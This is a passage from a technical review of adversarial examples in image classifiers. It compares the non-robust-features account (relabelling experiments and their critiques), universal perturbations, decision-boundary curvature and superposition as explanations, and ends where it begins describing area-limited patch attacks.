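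## How much usable class information the patterns carry

A pattern can look like a bird and make a network label an image "bird" without containing anything that helps to recognise real birds. To test whether the patterns contain such information, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a new model on images in which the perturbation was the only systematic link between picture and label. They then tested whether the model could classify ordinary photographs.

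### Training on images that look mislabelled

On CIFAR-10, the experiment has six steps:

1. Train a standard model on the ordinary training images.
2. Pick a target label at random for each training image. A photograph of a dog might get the target "ship".
3. Perturb the image towards the target within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the model classifies it as a ship.
4. Replace the correct label with the target. The picture still shows a dog, but its label is now "ship".
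5. Train a new model from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new model on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with random labels. The new model scored 63.3% on the test, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original images and labels. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first model, the new model would have learned those quirks and scored about 10%.

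The perturbations that make a classifier label dogs as ships must therefore contain something that real photographs of ships also contain. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist partly because standard training rewards any property that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes of animal, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The new model's accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret, because 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in Restricted ImageNet are dogs. Unless the test set is rebalanced, a model that always predicts "dog" would be right about 58% of the time.

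### Why "non-robust" depends on the budget

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

- **Useful:** E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so the feature tends to be higher for one class than for the other.
- **Robustly useful:** E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so the feature still predicts the label after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for every image.

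A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition. Δ is the set of changes the budget permits, so the same feature can be robust under one budget and non-robust under another.

The same feature can be robust under one perturbation budget and non-robust under another. If a linear feature f(x) = w·x has an average y·f(x) of 0.5 and its absolute weights add up to 25, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower y·f(x) by 25ε on every image. At ε = 4/255 the average falls to 0.11, so the feature is robust. At 8/255 it falls to −0.28, so the feature is non-robust. If the weights are all the same size and the images come from CIFAR-10, the feature is also robust under any ℓ2 budget below about 1.1, including the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used.

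### Robust features that leak in

Robust features could also explain how the new model learned to recognise ships. The perturbations may shift these features slightly too, and a small shift in the same direction on thousands of images could be enough to learn from.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the attack can move the feature by 0.1 and targets are random, half the images labelled "cat" are cats with a value of 1.1, and half are dogs with a value of −0.9. The average is 0.1, so the feature weakly predicts the new label in the correct direction.

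Ilyas and colleagues controlled for this by shifting the labels instead of drawing them at random. On CIFAR-10, every airplane gets the target "automobile", every automobile gets "bird", and so on. In the cat and dog example, all the images labelled "cat" would be dogs, with a robust feature value of −0.9. A new model that learned from this feature would do worse than chance on the ordinary test.

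| Model used to make the perturbations | Targets | Correct label on ordinary test images | Shifted label on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | random | 63.3% | – |
| Standard | shifted | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | random | 25.2% | – |
| Robust | shifted | 5.8% | 65.5% |

In the second row, the new model relied more on the perturbations than on the objects in the pictures, even though the objects fully predicted the training labels. It could have reached 100% on the training set by learning from the objects alone, for example by labeling airplanes as automobiles. When the perturbations came from a robust model, which responds little to changes of this size, the new model learned from the objects instead.

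*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the leak directly by training a linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear model. The classifier scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set when trained with random targets and 6.8% when trained with shifted targets. A fair part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets may therefore come from robust features, and non-linear ones could account for more. The 43.7% accuracy with shifted targets is much safer evidence. Goh proved the ten features robust only up to an ℓ2 change of 0.25, half the attack's budget, but the below-chance score with shifted targets suggests that the attack didn't reverse them.

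### The same experiment with universal perturbations

Park and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment with universal perturbations on ResNet-18 networks. They chose one target for each batch of images and added the same pattern to every image in the batch. The table shows the new models' accuracy on ordinary test images, where chance is 10%.

| Dataset | Budget | Image-specific perturbations | Universal perturbations |
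|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10 | ℓ2 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

A new model can learn something from universal patterns, but far less than from image-specific ones. The gap is large under both norms and at both image sizes, so neither the choice of norm nor the image size is likely to be the cause.

The procedure itself might affect the result, because Park and colleagues had to change it in two ways. First, they left out the training images on which a universal pattern failed, and cut the image-specific training set to the same size to keep the comparison fair. Second, they balanced the classes so that the original label could not be used to predict the new one. Matching the set sizes controls for the quantity of data, but probably not for its content. Universal patterns tend to work better on plain pictures than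 on finely detailed ones, so the remaining images may be less varied.

The second change is more worrying because a new model could memorise the few distinct patterns, fit the training set perfectly and learn nothing about photographs. Park and colleagues checked this by using more distinct patterns and, separately, by making the patterns look more varied, but neither helped much. However, separate searches for the same target tend to return similar shapes, so using more patterns may add little variety.

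For this reason, the experiment gives stronger evidence that information is present than that it is absent. If a new model scores 60%, it must have learned something useful from the perturbations. A score of 23% could mean either that the perturbations contained little useful information or that the model fit its training labels in an easier way.

### Is there any signal besides the leak?

Scores this low could come from leaked robust features alone. Park and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 scores over 30% when only its final classifier is trained and its internal features stay at their random starting values. That network was presumably trained on correct labels, which is a much easier task, but the comparison shows how little the models trained on universal patterns learned.

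Park and colleagues therefore ran two checks on ImageNet-M10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. In the first, they shifted the labels as Ilyas and colleagues had done. The new model's accuracy fell from 26.5% to at most 19.1%, still well above chance. Since the robust features now favoured the wrong label, they can't explain the remaining accuracy.

The second check is similar to Goh's. Park and colleagues ran the images with universal patterns through an already trained network, took the features from just before its final layer, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the images' random target labels from those features.

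| Source of the features | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 36.9% |
| Standard ResNet-18 from a different random start | 35.0% |
| Standard VGG-16 | 26.4% |
| Robust network | 22.3% |

Features from standard networks fit the signal better than those from robust networks, even when the standard network played no part in making the patterns. But 22.3% is more than twice chance, so a good deal of leakage is evidently possible, and the VGG-16 features are only four points better. All four networks had already learned from correctly labelled photographs, which gives the linear classifiers an advantage over a model trained from scratch and probably explains why two of them beat that model's 26.5%.

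The shifted labels are the stronger of the two checks. The scaling test also makes it unlikely that leakage is the main source of the signal, because even a strongly amplified universal pattern had no effect on a robust model.

### Transfer between models

If two independently trained networks respond to the same perturbation in the same way, the simplest explanation is that they have learned some of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The designs that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often by the adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but this is what we would expect if both results depend on shared features.

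By this measure too, universal perturbations use less of what networks have in common. Park and colleagues made universal and image-specific perturbations on a ResNet-18 at an ℓ2 budget of 6.0, then tested them on another ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. They excluded images that already belonged to the target class, and kept only perturbed images that had fooled the original network so that the lower success rate of universal perturbations couldn't bias the comparison. On both test networks, image-specific perturbations produced the target label more often than universal ones for all ten classes.

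This result is compatible with universal patterns' reputation for working across networks, because the test here was stricter. The second network had to give one particular label, which is much better evidence that it has detected the same thing. The 2016 experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label as a success, and by that measure every pattern fooled every other network on at least 39% of images.

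### From one image to 256

Park and colleagues investigated where the information goes by varying the size of the base set, K, on ImageNet-M10 at an ℓ2 budget of 6.0.

| Images sharing a perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new model | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The fall isn't smooth. Accuracy is slightly higher at K = 4 than at K = 2, and most of the remaining loss comes between 8 and 32 images. Park and colleagues used one fixed group of training settings for this series, whereas the 23.2% in the main experiment was the best result from a search over several. That may be why even the figure for K = 256 is lower. (It matches the 19.1% from the shifted labels only by coincidence.)

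The variety of the images seems to matter less than their number. When Park and colleagues took the base set from a single class, such as dogs, accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 23.9%. With a single original ImageNet class, such as one breed of terrier, accuracy was 27.1%. Two photographs of terriers still differ in pose, lighting and background, and a pattern has to work despite these differences.

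The loss seems too large to be explained by the images sharing the budget alone. If a pattern for two images were just two image-specific perturbations added together, each with half the budget, a new model should learn about as much from K = 2 at ε = 6 as from K = 1 at ε = 3. Park and colleagues found 57.1% for the first and 76.6% for the second.

The test favors the budget-splitting explanation because it cuts each image's budget more than sharing a pattern normally would. Two perturbations at right angles to each other can each have an ℓ2 norm of 4.2 and add up to a norm of only 6. Even so, halving the budget did not lower the score from the 74.5% that K = 1 reached at ε = 6. The test does leave one possibility open. In a shared pattern, each image also receives the part made for the other image, which could act as noise that makes learning harder, and the ε = 3 perturbations have no such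 part.

Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation is different in kind because it must interact with different non-robust features in different images. This fits the two-image example from the section on how attacks work, where the pixel value with the strongest effect on each image was useless to a shared pattern because the effects had opposite signs.

### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

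The original experiment shows that the perturbations found by one standard attack contain useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations of the same size don't. Nakkiran trained ten extra CIFAR-10 networks and changed the quantity that the attack minimises to

L(f(x + δ), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y).

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target t. The second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ predicting the correct label y, so the attack avoids any change that would make networks in general more likely to predict t. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment.

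| Budget and attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network | New model: correct label | New model: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, modified | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 2.5, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2 2.5, modified | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fools its own network almost every time, but its perturbations have almost no effect on a new network, and a model trained on them learns only from the objects. With the ordinary ℓ∞ attack, the new model predicted the shifted label more often than the correct one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found at their smaller ℓ2 budget. So models don't always rely more on non-robust features when robust ones are available.

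Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile features by any sensible standard. Each image is all black or all white, with slightly noisy pixel values near −1 or +1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on nearly every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data and became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels.

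Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing the quirks of individual models won't remove the problem. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transfer between models nor help a new model learn, which strengthens the link between those two properties. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Both experiments can be right, because the relabelling experiment describes the perturbations that a particular attack finds, not every perturbation within the budget.

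Nakkiran also objects that, under the definition Ilyas and colleagues use, every dataset has non-robust features, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real images. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but it doesn't undermine the experiment. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if the attack had reversed only a useless, fragile part of such a feature, the new model would have learned the shifted labels from the robust part. Instead, the model did well on the correct labels.

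Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both sides' experiments on CIFAR-10. Their new models scored 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for shifted ones with ordinary perturbations, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's kind. To estimate how common each kind is in an ordinary targeted attack, they measured how much the perturbation in each successful adversarial example changed the average output of four other networks trained in the same way. If the change was less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes, the perturbation probably made little use of features in the data.

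| ℓ∞ budget | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

The figures are the shares of successful adversarial examples below that threshold. At 1/255, most successful attacks on the standard model exploit something peculiar to that model, while at 8/255 almost none do. The budget therefore affects what kind of weakness an attack exploits as well as how often it succeeds. The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, but the same decline appears at stricter thresholds. The measure also depends on the assumption that whatever the five networks share comes from the data, when some of it could come from their identical design and training.

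Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object to calling these features useful at all. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, a non-robust one that keeps mainly what a standard model responds to and a robust one that keeps mainly what a robust model responds to. They then trained networks on each version without labels, for example by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give altered copies of the same picture similar internal values. Networks trained this way reached 79% of their accuracy with ordinary images when trained on the robust version, but only 43% when trained on the non-robust version. The non-robust figure was 31% with the least favourable of four training methods. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods.

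Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That seems too strong, because these features help to classify unseen photographs. A method that learns without labels is less likely to pick up a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label well, because its training doesn't reward predicting labels. But their results do limit what the 63.3% means, since the information is much less usable by models that don't learn from labels than by those that do.

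### Non-robust features in biomedical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, 2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans. They shrank the images to 32×32 pixels, used image-specific perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

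The new models scored well above chance on all five sets. They scored 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where chance is 50%. Mouton and colleagues don't report a version with shifted labels, so leaked robust features may account for part of these scores.

They also compared standard and adversarially trained models, on clean test images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage.

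| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST | adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Models trained only on non-robust features mostly dropped to just above chance accuracy on the damaged images, with PneumoniaMNIST as the exception. These features therefore carry real class information, but a model can use it only when new images closely resemble the training images. Accuracy may also drop on images from a different hospital's scanner, though Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial damage.

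Because the budget is part of the definition, they repeated the main comparison at 8/255. The adversarially trained models became slightly less accurate on every dataset, as expected, since training at a larger budget keeps them from relying on more features. The models trained only on non-robust features improved slightly on some datasets and got worse by a larger margin on others, but all stayed well above chance. Useful non-robust features therefore exist at 8/255 as well as at 4/255, although the amount a new model can learn from them depends on the budget. A larger budget doesn't reliably give the model more to learn. Park and colleagues found a similar result with image-specific perturbations, which gave 76.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 74.5% at 6.

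### Recognisable patterns are worse teaching material

New models trained on image-specific perturbations that look like noise reach about three times the raw accuracy of models trained on universal patterns. This is surprising because people can often name a universal pattern's target class, and the most bird-like parts of a pattern targeting "bird" are the ones that most often make the network predict "bird".

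Non-robust features may be weak but numerous, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) assumes in its artificial test data. If so, an image-specific attack can use a different few for each photograph, and a training set of thousands of photographs would cover many of them. A universal pattern can use only the few that work on almost every photograph. This would explain why a new model learns so little from universal patterns, but not why the few remaining features look like birds.

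*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that non-robust features respond to small patterns that mean nothing to people but are typically entangled with larger, recognisable ones. If so, a search for the small patterns might also produce a faint bird's head, and the head that people notice may not be what the network mainly responds to.

The base-set experiment suggests that the loss of usable class information and the appearance of recognisable shapes have partly separate causes. With 16 images, most of the usable information is already gone and the new model's accuracy has dropped to 34.3%, but the shapes become obvious to a person only at around 64 images.

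## Explanations of why small patterns control the output

A universal pattern can override the content of most photographs, although it seems to contain little that would help another network learn the target class. Researchers have looked for explanations in the shape of the boundaries between classes, the way networks store features, and the training data.

### Shared directions at the decision boundary

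At a decision boundary, two classes tie for the top score, and the label changes from one side to the other. Let r(x) be the smallest ℓ2 change that moves an image x to the boundary. Like the shortest path from a point to a wall, r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction, called the normal, shows which way the boundary faces near x.

If the normals to the decision boundaries near different images pointed in unrelated directions, a universal pattern could do little better than random noise. Noise is spread over all d directions, so only about 1/√d of its length points along any one normal, and it needs a norm of about √d times the length of r(x) to cross the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this scaling to estimate that a norm of 20,000 would be needed for ImageNet. Their universal patterns had a norm of only 2,000, so the normals near different images must be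 correlated.

To test this on CaffeNet, they computed r(x) for many validation images, scaled each vector to length 1 and made the vectors the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly the columns line up with each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie on one line, so only one singular value is above zero. The singular values fall slowly for random columns but fell quickly for CaffeNet, so most of its normals lie largely in a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions.

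A random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the top 100 directions, out of roughly 150,000, fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise and 85% for the pattern found by the search. The shared subspace also explains why a search needs so few images, since a small sample is enough to find the main directions.

However, flipping a gradient's sign does not change the singular values. For the gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3) in the earlier two-image example, the leading direction is (0, 1), which has opposite effects on the two images.

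The same problem appears in a theorem from *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017). They assume that the boundary is flat near each image and that its normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Some vector v then changes the label of all but a fraction q of images, but only if the attacker can choose for each image whether to add or subtract v. The norm of v is at most √(e·m)/q times the distance to the boundary, where e ≈ 2.718.

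For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000 and q = 0.2, the limit is 261 times the distance to the boundary. On ImageNet that distance is about 52 (20,000 divided by √d), so the theorem guarantees a pattern with a norm of at most about 13,500, which is nearly seven times the budget that was enough in practice. The flat model is therefore consistent with the smaller patterns found in practice but doesn't predict them.

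### Curved boundaries

Suppose an image is 1 unit from the boundary, and we move it sideways, parallel to the nearest part of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius 5, the image crosses it after 3 units, because it starts 4 units from the circle's centre and 4² + 3² = 5². It also crosses after 3 units in the opposite direction, so a perturbation shared across images no longer depends on them all needing the same sign.

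In the 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this positive curvature. They prove that if the boundary near most images has curvature of at least κ along most directions in some m-dimensional subspace, then random vectors from that subspace are universal perturbations. The necessary norm is about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, again with the distance to the boundary set to 1. The theorem requires no assumptions about the normals.

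Researchers tested the curvature explanation on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Using 100 training images, they averaged the second derivatives at the decision boundary and kept the most positively curved directions. Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the norm that random noise needs. The 2016 algorithm for universal perturbations did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals to the boundary did clearly worse.

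The curved subspace also overlapped with the one for another network design, which would help to explain why patterns transfer between networks. Because the subspace contains many directions, training a network to resist ten patterns leaves many others that can still fool it. There is less evidence for ImageNet networks. It consists mainly of cross-sections of the boundary, which curve strongly along universal patterns and hardly at all along random directions.

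*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, cautions that a curved boundary isn't always easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on the boundary's distance from the input. Curvature also doesn't explain why a network has these shared directions.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that networks need the directions that adversarial attacks exploit in order to classify images. They computed the curved directions separately for each class. Moving almost any image forwards or backwards along a positively curved direction for "frog" steadily raised the frog score. In one example, adding faint diamond-shaped striping made a CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog. Moving images along negatively curved directions pushed them out of the class, and moving them along flat ones had little effect.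 Because the networks use the same directions to recognise real frogs, Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing them to gain robustness must reduce accuracy.

### Features that share dimensions

One explanation from interpretability research is that a network's features interfere with each other. A layer with 512 hidden values can store at most 512 features as directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to store many more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, and this overlap causes the interference.

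For example, a network might store three features in a plane as unit vectors a, b and c, 120 degrees apart. It measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the inner product of its hidden values with that feature's vector. Each pair of vectors has an inner product of −1/2, and a + b + c = 0. If an attacker lowers features b and c by 1 each, the hidden values change by −b − c, which equals a. The readout of a rises by 1, half of it from each lowered feature, although the attacker did not change feature a. A real increase of 1 in feature a would change the hidden values by the same amount, so the network cannot distinguish the two.

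In general, if feature i has strength sᵢ and direction vᵢ, then

readout of feature j = sⱼ + Σ sᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can change many of them together.

Many weak overlaps between features should help an attacker far more under an ℓ∞ budget than under an ℓ2 budget. Suppose each feature has its own input value, and 100 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can raise the target's readout by ε directly and by another 10ε through the other features. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the total gain is at most √(1 + 100 × 0.01)·ε, or about 1.4ε.

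The example also suggests when an attack that uses interference can be universal. Lowering b and c raises a on every image if their strengths can become negative. Otherwise, lowering b works only on images that contain b, and a universal attack has to rely mostly on adding features that overlap positively with the target.

### Testing superposition in small networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarely active. In the training data, each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Gorton and Lewis attacked the networks with ℓ2 perturbations of 10% of the average input norm.

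Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With an attack designed for these networks, the correlation between the two was about 0.99. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features stored per dimension. The average overlap was about twice as large in a standard network as in a robust one.

This is good evidence of causation in toy networks, although changing how often features are active also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in test data should have made the networks with more superposition look safer, not more vulnerable.

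For real networks, they used four ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, one standard and three robust. They could not change superposition directly, so they estimated it with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to reconstruct a layer's hidden values from a few active features at a time. The more robust the ResNet, the smaller the reconstruction error, which they interpret as less superposition. Image-specific attacks with several gradient steps raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

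The reconstruction result shows that robustness affects a proxy for superposition, but not that superposition affects robustness. The result also fits the non-robust-feature account, because a network that has learned to ignore fragile features has fewer features to store and should be easier to reconstruct.

### A narrow layer in a vision transformer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled superposition with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They began with linear toy networks in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This let them check whether an attack had changed the correct label.

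With five hidden values, accuracy under attack fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for 20. In a separate test with as many hidden values as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. The directions of the perturbations also matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is partly expected, because the predicted direction is the gradient of a linear score, which a gradient attack follows.

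When the input values were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs for neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Shared training data is not always enough for attacks to transfer, because feature arrangement also matters.

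The researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 2, 3, 5 or 10 hidden values in the narrow layer, five networks for each width. They attacked single images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. For each successful attack they compared two lists, leaving out the original and the new class:

- how much the perturbation pushes each class score, according to the gradients at the pixels
- how much each class's direction in the narrow layer overlaps with the direction from the original class to the new one

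| Hidden values | Correlation of the two lists | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In a narrow layer, the overlaps between classes predict which other scores an attack will change. For instance, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation also weakened with width on CIFAR-100, falling from 0.61 with 20 hidden values to 0.34 with 100. Part of this effect follows from the layer's width, because with only two hidden values an attack has few ways to move the ten scores independently.

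The last column is evidence against superposition as the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 values removed most of the overlap between classes, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The narrowest networks kept a larger share of their clean accuracy (20%, against 15% for the widest). Stevinson and colleagues reasonably take the flat column as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of low capacity. But it also means the experiment shows an effect on the structure of attacks, not on how often they succeed. Superposition in earlier layers, which they did not vary, could still cause much of the vulnerability.

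The effect on structure doesn't require an explicit bottleneck. In CIFAR-10 transformers without one, stronger weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Neither superposition study tested universal perturbations. The closest evidence comes from *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks that are easy to compress because their largest weights are concentrated in a few neurons or directions. A layer with four singular values of 5 amplifies any change at most fivefold. A layer with one singular value of 10 and three of zero has the same sum of squared weights, but it amplifies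 changes along one direction tenfold. In the first layer, that direction is the same for every image, so it is a natural candidate for a universal attack. Barsbey and colleagues report that such sensitive directions contribute to universal adversarial examples and persist under adversarial training.

### Which explanations can be true together

One explanation attributes the effect to useful but non-robust features in the data. The relabelling experiment supports it for image-specific perturbations. On this account, a universal pattern works by adding the few faint but predictive features that are effective on nearly every photograph.

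These explanations overlap more than they conflict. Any successful attack has to cross a decision boundary, so shared boundary directions describe the weakness but don't explain its cause. Those directions could come from useful features, as Jetley and colleagues argue, or from interference between stored features. A network may also store its non-robust features in superposition.

They differ on what would remove the weakness:

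| Account | What should make a universal attack need a larger budget |
|---|---|
| Shared boundary directions | fewer directions along which the boundary curves around many images |
| Superposition | more room for the same features, so that they overlap less |
| Non-robust features | training that stops the network from using faint but predictive patterns |

The most useful comparison would be between networks that learned the same features from the same images but have different amounts of room to store them. If universal attacks need a much larger budget against the networks with more room, interference is a major cause. If the budget hardly changes, the features themselves are the likelier cause. The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues can't distinguish between these causes, because all their inputs are equally genuine evidence and there are no fragile features to exploit. The transformer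 results weakly suggest that the features are the cause, but only for the last layer and for image-specific attacks.

Knowing which features a universal "bird" pattern activates inside a network would also help distinguish two explanations. A pattern that works through useful features should activate ones that also respond to real birds, while one that works through interference should activate many unrelated features whose directions happen to overlap with "bird". The patterns' appearance gives mixed evidence. Park and colleagues' most effective patches looked like parts of birds, but Huang and colleagues' building-like patterns caused a CLIP encoder to output "jay" or "ray".

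Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose another geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They argue that the set of all inputs a network confidently assigns to a class, including those that look like noise to people, has so many dimensions that every image lies close to it. They predict that robust accuracy falls as the number of dimensions rises. This closeness would explain why small budgets are enough for image-specific attacks. It doesn't by itself explain universal attacks, because the nearest "cat" input could lie in a different direction from each image.

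### How far attacks move the hidden values

All these accounts concern what happens inside the network, but robustness tests usually count only changed labels. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured both what happens inside the network and how often labels change, using 48 small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had standard training, and the other 45 were adversarially trained using three kinds of single-step attack at five budgets.

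The attacks differ in how they scale the gradient g:

- **FGSM** changes every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
- **The "ℓ2" attack** uses ε·g/‖g‖₂.
- **The "ℓ∞" attack** uses ε·g/‖g‖∞, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full ε.

The researchers recorded the 64 values of the last hidden layer for clean and attacked digits and mapped them in three dimensions. They then measured how far the attack moved each digit, relative to the typical distance between two clean digits, and how often the clean version was still among the attacked version's ten nearest neighbours.

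The ℓ∞-trained networks looked the most robust when each network was tested on the attack used in its own training. At 32/255 they lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 32.6 for the FGSM-trained networks. But averaged over all three attacks, digits in the ℓ∞-trained networks moved the furthest of the three defended groups (0.233 of the typical distance) and had their clean version nearby in only 30% of cases.

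Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways. Most of the conflict comes from unequal attacks, as they partly acknowledge. FGSM and the "ℓ∞" attack have the same nominal budget, but at 8/255 the average ℓ2 norm of the change was 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the "ℓ∞" attack. When all the networks face the same attack at 32/255, accuracy also ranks the ℓ∞-trained networks last among the defended ones, under each of the three attacks. FGSM reduced the accuracy of these networks by 72.1 points.

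The map may also exaggerate the movement. In the original 64 dimensions, even the standard networks under FGSM at 16/255 kept the clean version among the ten nearest neighbours in 87% of cases. On the map, the average for the ℓ∞-trained networks at that budget was 55%. The hidden-layer measurements are still useful because they detect damage too small to change a label. But the attacks were image-specific, and on every account above a successful attack moves the hidden values, so the results don't favour one account over another.

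### What a norm budget cannot reach

Some of a network's mistakes involve whole objects. An object that covers a sixteenth of a 224×224 image replaces 9,408 pixel values. If each value changes by 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 29, nearly five times the budget of 6.0 that Park and colleagues used.

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) limited the area of the change to at most a sixteenth of the image, instead of limiting its norm. They adjusted the internal values of BigGAN, an image generator, until it produced a patch that made a ResNet-50 choose a target class. The search averaged over many photographs, positions and distortions, so each patch was meant to work across all the photographs used, which could be a single class such as bees. A penalty on abrupt pixel changes discouraged fine texture.

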